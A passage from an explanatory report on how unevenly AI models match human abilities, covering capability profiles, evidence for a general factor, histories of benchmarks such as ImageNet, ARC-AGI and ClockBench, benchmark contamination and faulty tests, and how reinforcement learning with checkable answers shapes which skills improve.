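| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models got zero for storing new long-term memories. The tasks for this ability include summarising the end of a novel draft the user shared the day before, and formatting a balance sheet by a standard discussed earlier in the week. Both models scored four for retrieving stored knowledge, with four of the six points for quickly producing ideas and names and none of the four for avoiding made-up facts.

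GPT-5's four points for vision are also unevenly spread. It got two of four points for perception and two of three for generating images, but none for visual reasoning or for scanning a complex scene.

GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's, but its ten scores were also more uneven. Their standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 3.1 points, because mathematics gained six points and reasoning gained seven while three abilities gained nothing. The index in the Gemini example moved in the opposite direction. The two results don't contradict each other, since they concern different models and tasks, but neither is enough on its own to show whether AI is becoming more or less uneven.

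A maximum of ten points per ability also limits what the profile can show. GPT-5's ten for mathematics means only that it reached the standard of a well-educated adult, and a system that outdid every mathematician would get the same score. As more abilities reach ten, the spread between scores will have to shrink, even if the system far exceeds people at some of them.

There appears to be no 2026 update. On 19 August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A paper on how people and AI influence each other's thinking, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), also uses the 2025 table for its frontier model. The 57% figure therefore describes GPT-5 and is a poor guide to later systems.

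In March 2026, Google DeepMind published its own framework for comparing AI with human mental abilities, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) draw on psychology and neuroscience. But in an announcement with the same title, Burnell and Kelly (2026) said that the field lacked the tools to test general intelligence and launched a public contest to build them.

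### Objections to the ten-ability profile

Basing the definition on an established theory of human abilities gives it some stability, because the list of abilities is hard to change when a new model does well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, credits the definition for this but points out that many choices remain. Someone still has to adapt the human tests, weight the abilities, decide under what conditions to test memory, and combine the results. For instance, a chatbot could do much better at the memory tasks if it is allowed to consult notes from last week's conversations.

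The method of combining scores has a particularly large effect. Adding ten equally weighted scores lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so a system that could never form a new memory might still reach 90%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because at least one of its scores is zero. Neither method seems right for every purpose, since an assistant that answers one-off questions can do without long-term memory, but one that manages a project for months probably can't.

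*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* notes that the profile also leaves out six physical or sensory abilities included in the psychological theory, among them touch and control of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded these because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. This is reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but Moravec expected movement to be one of the last things machines would master, so a profile without it may understate how uneven AI is across everything people do.

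Tests designed for people may also suit machines badly. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a method for rating the demands of AI test questions, compares this to psychologists' use of different tests for children and adults. Researchers developed the categories of human ability by studying differences between people, and AI abilities may not divide up in the same way. Morris and colleagues add that human categories may cause researchers to miss skills that only machines have.

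### A profile for workplace tasks

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) builds profiles from tests designed for AI to try to avoid some of these problems. The researchers began with 18 abilities and collected more than 19,000 questions from existing benchmarks. Two language models rated how much of each ability every question required, from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the ratings disagreed, then merged the remaining 16 into eight groups because many of them tended to be needed for the same questions.

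Each system's abilities were estimated from the pattern of questions it got right and wrong. In the statistical model used, a system is more likely to succeed when its level in an ability, *c*, exceeds the question's demand for that ability, *D*. If a question requires several abilities, the smallest margin, *c* − *D*, matters most, though good margins in the other abilities can compensate a little.

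The study tested three systems each from Google and OpenAI. All six had a similar profile, scoring highest on factual knowledge, social understanding and language, and lowest on planning, practical reasoning about actions, and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight). On the study's logarithmic scale, average scores by ability ranged from 5.59 for factual knowledge to 0.29 for object permanence, while the systems' overall averages ranged only from about 2.6 to 3.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest system overall, stood out mainly in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next best system scored 2.37.

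These seemingly large differences between abilities are hard to interpret because Prunty and colleagues define the levels separately for each ability and don't assume that a demand of 4 on memory is as hard as a demand of 4 on social understanding. The raw results are much closer together. Average accuracy was 45.8% on questions involving object permanence, 65.2% on those involving social understanding, and between 56% and 59% for the other six groups. Much of the apparent unevenness therefore comes from the ratings and the statistical model. The three weakest abilities were also the hardest to separate from the others.

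The researchers checked their method on 20 simulated systems with known abilities, and it recovered those abilities fairly well. But they used the same assumptions to create the simulated answers and to analyse them, so the check doesn't show that real systems follow those assumptions. There is also no human comparison group yet, so the study measures unevenness between abilities rather than jaggedness. The OpenAI systems it tested were small or older ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini), so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

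Social understanding was one of the systems' best abilities in Prunty and colleagues' study, which measured it with written tests, including stories about what characters believe. But Astra's largest gap on the everyday visual questions was in the social category, which required models to work out a social situation from a picture or a video clip. Both kinds of test can be labelled "social", but good results on one don't imply good results on the other.

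The researchers also surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of job to find out which abilities their work requires. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their work and divided 100 points among the abilities that each activity required. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and knowing how to carry out procedures received the most weight across nearly all activities. Planning was also a weak point for most of the systems. The study combines these weights with the systems' abilities into a score for each activity. It presents the scores as a way to choose tasks for a trial and doesn't claim that they show how often a system would succeed.

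Profiles can also miss unevenness within a single ability. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis of a maths benchmark on which a model scored 54% overall, but from 27% to 74% on individual topics. A single score for "mathematics" would have hidden a gap as large as many of the gaps between whole abilities.

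Researchers also study some abilities much more than others. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, sorted 15,934 papers on language models by the abilities they studied. More than a fifth dealt directly with the meaning of language, and about as many with reasoning, but six of the 14 abilities listed appeared in fewer than 2% of papers. Any profile of a model's abilities is likely to be least reliable for rarely studied ones like these, whether or not models are good at them.

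### The evidence for a general factor

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on two benchmarks and 0 that the orders were unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, and still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and programming.

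Statisticians can go further and estimate how much of the variation between models a general factor accounts for. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest dimension captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark contributed to it in the same direction. Other studies have found larger shares:

- *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac attributed 65.6% to a general factor.
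- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, though two further dimensions also stood out from chance.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.
- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

Comparing these figures for models with those for people is misleading because the groups are so different. According to the last paper, a general factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores, which makes models look at least as consistent as people. But AI models range from small, old ones to the largest and newest, and Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Similarly, if a psychologist gave a set of tests to children aged 5 to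 18, the older children would do better at nearly everything, even if mathematical and verbal skill were only weakly related among children of the same age.

Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that in an earlier study of 29 models, the main factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. That study found three factors rather than one. The *ADELE technical blog* takes such conflicting results as a sign that the sets of models or tests are too limited to show how AI abilities are organised. The tests may also overlap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a strong general factor and concludes from it that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

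Epoch AI's second dimension was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the article calls the dimension "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer work, and this did not automatically make its models exceptional at mathematics.

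This matters for interpreting the general factor. The factor may be "deep", meaning that one underlying ability makes models better at everything, or "contingent", meaning that developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though it notes that such data might still improve models at other tasks.

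### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because benchmark results agree so well, Epoch AI combines them into one number per AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index links easier benchmarks to harder ones, so it can compare models from different years even if no single test suits both. It uses the statistical model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which also supplied the previous section's formula for parity. According to Epoch AI, models are likely to reach the top scores on a benchmark quickly if its scores rise steeply with capability.

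Equal distances on this scale don't necessarily represent equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ. A rise from 85 to 100 and one from 115 to 130 are both 15 points, but they aren't necessarily equal gains in intelligence. Assumptions in the statistical model determine the index's spacing, and the index measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is related to capability but isn't the same thing.

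Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, object to summarising a model's ability with a single number. They tested 304 models on Chinese-language tasks in seven fields and ranked them under three sets of weights, which emphasised general, professional or reasoning tasks. They report that a model's rank shifted by 11.4 places, compared with about five on older benchmarks, and conclude that modern models are specialised rather than generally superior. One model ranked eighth overall but 32nd for professional work.

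Such a fall could matter a great deal to someone choosing a model for a law firm. But 11.4 places is a small shift among 304 models. If the three rankings were unrelated, a model's best and worst places would be about 150 apart on average. The result therefore fits a strong general factor with some specialisation. Many models may also score so similarly that a tiny difference moves them several places.

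### How a general factor fits with jaggedness

A strong general factor can coexist with jaggedness, because the factor describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness describes how they differ from people. The following table uses invented scores for three models and assumes that people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on each task.

| | Maths | Programming | Everyday pictures | Jaggedness index |
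|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 30 | 40 | 30 | 1.08 |
| Model Q | 50 | 60 | 40 | 1.31 |
| Model R | 70 | 80 | 50 | 1.55 |
| People (average) | 50 | 50 | 90 | |

The models rank in the same order on every task, and the correlation between scores on any two tasks is exactly 1, so one general factor accounts for all the variation between the models. Yet R scores 20 points above people in maths, 30 above in programming and 40 below on pictures. The best model is also the most jagged, because each step up the general factor adds 20 points in maths and programming but only 10 on pictures.

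Each score is *a* + *bg*, where *g* is the model's general ability, *a* is the score at *g* = 0, and *b* is how much the score rises for each unit of *g*. For models P, Q and R, *g* is 0, 1 and 2. Maths scores are 30 + 20*g*, and picture scores are 30 + 10*g*. The gap from the human average *μ* is *a* + *bg* − *μ*, so it depends partly on the task's starting score and on how well people do at the task.

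Correlations don't reflect either of these. If all three models lost 20 points on the picture questions, the correlations would still be exactly 1, but every model would be 20 points further behind people. Human scores aren't part of the calculation. The general factor alone is enough to predict that R will match people on pictures before Q does if both improve equally fast, but not whether either model will match people on pictures before it matches them at maths.

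Adding people to the table as a fourth test-taker lowers the correlation between maths and picture scores from 1 to 0.31. People tie with Q at maths and beat R by 40 points on pictures. No single ranking can be right for both tasks, because R beats people at maths but loses to them on pictures. A real index of general capability would have the same problem. It can rank models well and still have no single score that corresponds to "human level".

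## Which gaps have closed, and how long did they take?

Anyone who wants to know when AI caught up with people therefore has to look at each task separately. The table covers tasks that AI systems once did badly enough for people to remark on it. Several rows draw on Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, and on *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project on how long machines take to go from poor to superhuman at a skill.

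| Task | Weakness on record | Human baseline | Parity | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit poker | 1984 | Average player | 1997 | Unbeatable (2015) |
| Recognising objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 2010 | 5.1% errors | February 2015 | About half the human error rate (2017) |
| Maths, language models | 2023 | Olympiad gold medal | 2025 | Gold, 35 points (2025) |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 2023 | 81.2% (experts) | Late 2024 | 93% (2025) |
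| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | May 2025 (3.0%) | At most 100% | At most 5 points short | 95.0% |
| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | March 2026 (0.50%) | 100% | Not on the standard harness | 62.7% |
| Reading analogue clocks (ClockBench) | By early 2025 | 90.7% | Not yet | 66.7% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 2024 (about 12%) | About 72% | Within 6 points by early 2026 | 66.3%, or 72.6% on a harder successor |
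| Driving | First road tests over 15 years ago | Human drivers' safety | In some cities, by 2025 | About 450,000 Waymo trips a week |

### Object recognition

From 2010, researchers competed each year to build programs that sorted photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Under the usual scoring, a program got an image right if the correct label was among its five guesses. The winning program's error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. It fell to 16.4% in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won. People's error rate was 5.1%, and a Microsoft system got below that in February 2015, at 4.94%. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, programs took three years to get within twice the human error rate, two more to match it, and another two to halve it.

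The parity date is approximate, because Microsoft's margin was 0.16 points and about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. People and programs also made different mistakes. People confused similar breeds of dog or didn't know that a category existed, so they failed from not having learned a long list of labels rather than from poor vision. The program did worse on pictures that require knowledge of context. This weakness remains more than a decade later, as GPT-6 Astra still trails people on everyday questions about what a picture implies.

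How long object recognition took also depends on the starting point. It took five years, from 2010 to 2015, or 27 years if one counts from Moravec's 1988 remark about machine perception.

### Arithmetic and competition maths

The 2023 study of consultants listed basic maths among language models' surprising weaknesses, and a year later a leading model still had trouble telling whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. There is no clear date when models matched people at arithmetic, because a model can get one sum right and a similar one wrong, and a model with access to a calculator largely avoids the problem.

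Competitions give firmer dates. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems and earned 28 points, enough for silver. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems then took days. A year later, Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5 hours, earning 35 points and a gold medal. Going from "bad at basic maths" to parity with the best school-age mathematicians therefore took about two years, although the system that won gold was a different kind of product from the chatbots that failed.

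Stanford HAI reports that by the end of 2025 leading models matched or beat top contestants on math problems that only require an answer, but remained well below people on problems that require a proof. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems, Aletheia scored 91.9%, the version of Deep Think that won the gold medal scored 65.7%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 35.7%. One company's gold medal was therefore not good evidence of how well other leading models could write proofs.

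Research-level math problems followed quickly. At the end of 2025, the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose problems can take experienced mathematicians days, was 31.3%. OpenAI reports a score of 98% for Astra. Epoch AI, which runs the test, released a corrected set of problems in June 2026, so the two scores come from different versions, but the corrections are unlikely to explain a 67-point difference.

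### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests are designed to measure how well a system handles problems it has not practised. In ARC-AGI-2, a model must work out a rule from a few solved grid puzzles and apply it to a new grid. The best score was 3.0% in May 2025. A version of Gemini Deep Think had reached 84.6% by February 2026, and OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% in September 2026. Since no group of people can score above 100%, any remaining gap is at most five points. The rise from 3.0% to 95.0% took 16 months, with nearly nine tenths of the gain in the first nine.

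In ARC-AGI-3, the next version of the benchmark, a system explores unfamiliar games without instructions and has to infer the rules and the goal before it can plan (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

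Astra scored much higher with a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model, returns the model's moves and controls what the model retains between moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000 with the adapter and 62.7% for about $26,000 without it.

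Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 54.9 points more than Sol. Switching Astra to the adapter added another 37.2 points, or 40% of the total difference. The adapter also made more difference than reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

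OpenAI had found something similar in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

Which score is fairer depends on whether the comparison is with people or with earlier models. A person playing an unfamiliar game remembers their reasoning from one move to the next, so there is a case for letting a model keep its own. By that measure Astra has reached parity, and ARC Prize adds that it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But comparing scores from different harnesses doesn't show how much models have improved since March. If retained reasoning helped Sol so much, it might also have raised the 0.50% that the best model scored at launch. On a like-for-like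 basis, the score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months, which is still 37.3 points short of 100%.

### Reading clocks

Clock reading became a standard example of a task that is easy for people but hard for otherwise capable AI models. *Lost in Time* tested seven models in February 2025, and the best gave the exact time for only 22.6% of 62 clock images. ClockBench followed in September with 180 clock faces. The best model tested read 13.3% of them correctly, while five people averaged 89.1%.

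The reported size of this gap has depended heavily on the pictures used, so the lower score doesn't mean that models had got worse. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* mentions an earlier Chinese study in which GPT-4o got 54.8% on a mixture of clocks and gauges.

By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6% on ClockBench, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, the web version of the AI Index chapter (the summary in the full report has 50.1%). *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the most recent figures, 66.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.7% for people. Models gained 37 points in the first half-year and 16 in the second. At the second pace, they would need about nine more months to match people, and possibly longer if the remaining clocks are the hardest ones. The leading model on Illingworth's list is older than Astra, so the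 gap may already be smaller.

When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes. When models did, their median errors ranged from about one hour to three hours. The worst models' wrong answers were no closer than random guesses, which would have a median error of three hours because two times on a twelve-hour dial can differ by at most six.

A model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it read clocks. In an earlier copy of the leaderboard for ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL led with 39.4%, while the version that reasons at length before answering scored 14.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 topped a popular chatbot ranking in March 2026 but read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly.

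The gap in reading clocks is still 24 points, although Illingworth argues that it "shut" once someone turned it into a benchmark. Illingworth plausibly attributes the improvement to the fact that a clock face has a right answer and developers can generate as many labelled examples as they like.

### Operating a computer

OSWorld tests AI agents, which are models that take actions by themselves, on ordinary tasks on a real computer. According to Stanford HAI, their scores rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of people, which puts the human score at about 72%. An agent that matched people would therefore still fail more than a quarter of the tasks.

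As agents approached the human score on OSWorld, researchers built a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is close to what people scored on the original, but the two scores can't be compared because the tasks are different. The first models tested on OSWorld 2.0 struggled even with many of its easier tasks, which showed that the original had measured only part of the skill of using a computer.

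No single date marks when AI systems matched people at operating a computer. They nearly closed the gap on one set of tasks, and researchers then started measuring a larger gap on longer tasks. The second measurement is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an agent, because people who work at a computer all day have to do the long tasks too.

### Driverless cars

Driving has taken much longer. Narayanan notes that Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. Stanford HAI dates mass-scale deployment to 2025, when Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities and China's Apollo Go completed 11 million driverless rides. These services still operate mostly where the weather is good, and remote staff can take over when necessary.

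The most likely reason for the delay is that a self-driving car has to handle events that almost never happen. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a serious accident once every million miles. A car that makes a serious mistake every 10,000 miles will look flawless in nearly every demonstration, yet it is 100 times as dangerous as a human driver. To catch up, its developers have to double the distance between mistakes 6.6 times. If mistakes come at a steady rate, that distance grows at the same pace as the time horizon, which METR found doubled every 20 months for Tesla's software. Matching human drivers would take 11 years at that pace.

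It also takes a long time to show that a car has caught up with human drivers. If human drivers average one accident per million miles, a car with the same accident rate has about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of covering three million miles without an accident. A company would then need about three million accident-free miles to be 95% confident that its cars are at least as safe as people. A major change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

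Benchmarks rarely test for this level of reliability. A few hundred questions are enough to show that a model is right 90% of the time, but too few to measure an error rate of one in 100,000. If people are extremely reliable at a task, a system may seem close to parity for years without reaching it.

### Reverse salients

Several weaknesses disappeared rather suddenly. One way this happens is that engineers solve the one problem holding back a system, and the whole system can then move forward because everything else was ready. The historian Thomas Hughes noticed that progress in the development of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem of this kind, which he called a reverse salient.

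Mollick applies the idea to AI in One Useful Thing, using presentation slides as his main example. For over a year, models had been able to do the intellectually demanding part, deciding what each slide should contain based on a book or a pile of sources. But they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Image generators could not help because they garbled words. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, which could produce coherent text and diagrams, and Google's NotebookLM began to make each slide as a single image. Mollick got usable decks in whatever style he asked for, including one inspired by 1980s punk.

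His evidence is a handful of his own trials, and he mentions that the images still had flaws and that he couldn't edit them. Still, the example explains why someone tracking the quality of finished slides might have seen little progress and then a jump. The models had long been good at summarising, but the slides weren't usable until the component that took longest to develop had improved.

Mollick adds that AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back. He gives the example of maths, where systems improved rapidly after their weakness became an obvious barrier. This may explain some of the short times in the table. A failure that nobody has measured may last much longer, since it is less likely to get attention from people with large budgets.

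### When a solved benchmark is not a closed gap

A model can reach the human score on a test without having the skill the test was meant to measure, for example when it has been trained for that test. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) examined whether extra training had taught GPT-4.1 to read clocks or only the patterns in its practice images. According to Stanford HAI's summary, training on 5,000 artificial clock images improved results on familiar designs but not on real photographs, distorted dials or clocks with thinner hands. Thinner hands would make little difference to a child who can tell the time.

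Training on a weakness isn't cheating, since practice is also how people learn to read clocks. The test of whether it worked is how well the model does on examples and related tasks that the training didn't cover. For clocks, the results are still poor:

- Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *It’s Time to Get It Right*, found that models had trouble with clocks in real-world settings.
- Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Motion*, filmed circular, straight and Vernier gauges in motion. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 could not read them reliably enough for safety-critical monitoring.
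- Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked image generators for three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Current models got all three right in 34% of images. When the request gave no time, 67% of images had every clock at 10:10, as in most watch advertisements. Supplying a drawn dial as a reference raised the success rate to 75%.

Stanford HAI reports results for 360 planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA, a conventional planning program that searches systematically through the possibilities. When researchers scrambled the descriptions to disguise the familiar structure, LAMA still solved 204 but GPT-5 solved only 152. This suggests that some of GPT-5's success depended on having seen similar puzzles before. It doesn't show how GPT-5 compares with people, who might also find the scrambled versions harder.

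Contamination is a cruder problem. If the test questions are in a model's training data, the model may have memorised the answers. In 2025, critics accused Meta of training its Llama 4 model on test data, which Meta disputed. MathArena reduces the risk by testing models on new maths contest problems soon after each contest. ClockBench keeps its full set of images private so that models can't memorise them, but a developer can still train a model on millions of similar clocks.

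Faulty questions can also lower a score. Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, describes an audit by OpenAI which found that, among 138 tasks that models often failed, at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, which raises scores. The published percentage could therefore be too high or too low.

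Stanford HAI's figure of 42% for faulty questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, may not apply to the whole test. Its chart labels the axis "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If it means that here, the rate across the whole test could be far lower.

An AI system can match people on a test and still have plenty of room to improve. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, AI agents draw floor plans of flats from about 20 photographs of each one. Gemini 4 Carbon and people both score 0.586, on a scale where random plans get 0 and perfect ones get 1. The gap on this test is zero, but an estate agent would want to check plans from either.

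### How long the gaps took

Among the tasks with a date for when AI matched people, graduate-level science questions took about one year, maths in language models about two, and object recognition five. Poker programs lost to world champions in 1984, beat the average player 13 years later, and became unbeatable 18 years after that. Summarising took longest, at 61 years. IBM had a program that extracted key sentences in 1958, but *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates human-level summaries to December 2019. It still calls the technology unreliable, because a 2019 study found factual errors in 8% to 30% of machine-written summaries.

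Even when two tasks are related, AI can match people at one many years before the other. Software matched people at naming the objects in photographs in February 2015, but models still trailed people at reading clocks in September 2026, more than eleven and a half years later.

These times are a biased sample, because most of them come from gaps that have closed. A gap that has stayed open for 40 years has no closing time to record. The bias also makes progress look as if it is speeding up. For example, if half of all weaknesses always took one year to overcome and the other half always took ten, progress would be steady. But a 2026 list of the weaknesses that researchers had documented since 2016 and AI had overcome would show a sudden drop. Those from 2016 would have taken 5.5 years on average, and those from 2017 to 2025 exactly one year, because the slower ones would still be open.

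Some of the acceleration in the real list is probably genuine, since models now improve at many tasks at once and the ARC-AGI scores rose very quickly, but the list can't show how much. A better estimate would start from every weakness researchers documented in a given year, including obscure ones, and count how many remained open at each later date. Without such a count, the one or two years that recent gaps took to close are a poor forecast of how long a weakness open today will last, particularly one that no developer is trying to fix.

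## What in training and design keeps some tasks behind?

How long a gap lasts depends partly on its cause. Developers can close some gaps by generating more practice examples, but others require a new way of building models, or experience that a system can gain only slowly. The best-studied cause is differences in feedback between tasks. Models improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check whether an answer is right.

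### Why automatic checks favour maths and code

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave its R1 model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The main paper on R1 is Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

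A common form of this training, called GRPO, compares the solutions to the same problem with one another. Each solution gets an advantage *A*, which is its reward *r* minus the group's average r̄, divided by the group's standard deviation *s*:

A = (r − r̄)/s

Training then makes the steps in solutions with a positive advantage more likely, and the steps in the others less likely. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has only a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so the method works best on tasks the model can already do some of the time.

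Reinforcement learning also takes a huge number of attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models for 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 solutions per problem, for a total of 1.6 million solutions. A program can easily check them all, but a person who spent one minute on each would need about 14 working years.

Karpathy, in a text that Willison quotes, lists three requirements for this kind of practice: the model must be able to start again after a failure, make many attempts efficiently, and get a score for each one. He considers verifiability the best predictor of what neural networks will learn to do well. The AI researcher Jason Wei goes further in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposing that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This "law" is a rule of thumb rather than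 a measured relationship.

Toner gives the example of planning a child's summer, which means scheduling camps of different lengths while considering reviews and friends' plans. None of it is intellectually demanding, but it is hard to say what a program should reward.

Software engineering falls in between, because automatic tests can check a program but take longer to run than comparing two numbers. DeepSeek-R1 had not yet improved notably at software engineering, according to Nature Asia. Models have since become so good at it that METR can no longer measure the best of them with its tasks, so slower checks did not hold progress back for long.

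### How far the training carries over

The lack of automatic checks for tasks other than maths matters because practice at maths often doesn't make models better at those tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at maths had not improved at other tasks.

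To find out why, the researchers trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on maths problems in two ways. One version imitated a stronger model's solutions, and the other used reinforcement learning with checked answers. The reinforcement-learning version rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on a coding test and from 10.7% to 65.4% on a planning test, and its score for following instructions stayed at about 70%. The imitation version did slightly better at planning, but it dropped to 21.9% in coding and 42.3% in following instructions. (The paper gives the reinforcement-learning version an average of 60.0% on four reasoning tests outside maths, but the four scores average 51.0%.)

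These benefits did not appear in every model. Cheng and colleagues used maths problems from the same project to train Qwen and Google's Gemma. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 maths problems improved Qwen's coding, but not its performance on every other task.

Cheng and colleagues explain this by treating a model's answer as two choices, first of a strategy and then of the steps to carry it out. In their simplified theory, training leaves only the strategies that worked best on similar training problems, and keeps their original proportions. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new task is then

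P(works after training) = P₀(survives and works) / P₀(survives)

where P₀ is the probability before training. Suppose a model chooses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only B and C work on the new task. It starts with a 50% chance of choosing well. If B and C survive training, the chance rises to 100%. If A and B survive, it falls to 30/80, or 37.5%, and if only A survives, it falls to zero. The same training can therefore help with one task and hurt another.

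The experiments partly support this account. On 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may have been rare rather than new, since a strategy that the model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

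Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer in both directions. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on either 5,000 maths problems with checked answers or 5,000 chat requests. A reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the responses to the chat requests.

| Training | School and contest maths (MATH500) | Harder contest maths (AIME) | Coding (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) |
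|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths, checked answers | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The chat-trained model had no correct answers to learn from, yet it improved at maths and coding almost as much as the maths-trained one. This counts against a strict version of Wei's law. But the model was small, the training was short, and training with checked answers still worked better on the hardest problems, which matter most for the best models.

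Training on questions with checkable answers helped much less with open-ended requests. A comparison model trained on 46 times as many of these questions still scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2, so more checkable questions don't seem to make up for a lack of feedback on open-ended answers. However, language models judged the open-ended answers in this test, and they may share some of the reward model's preferences.

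### Written criteria and model judges

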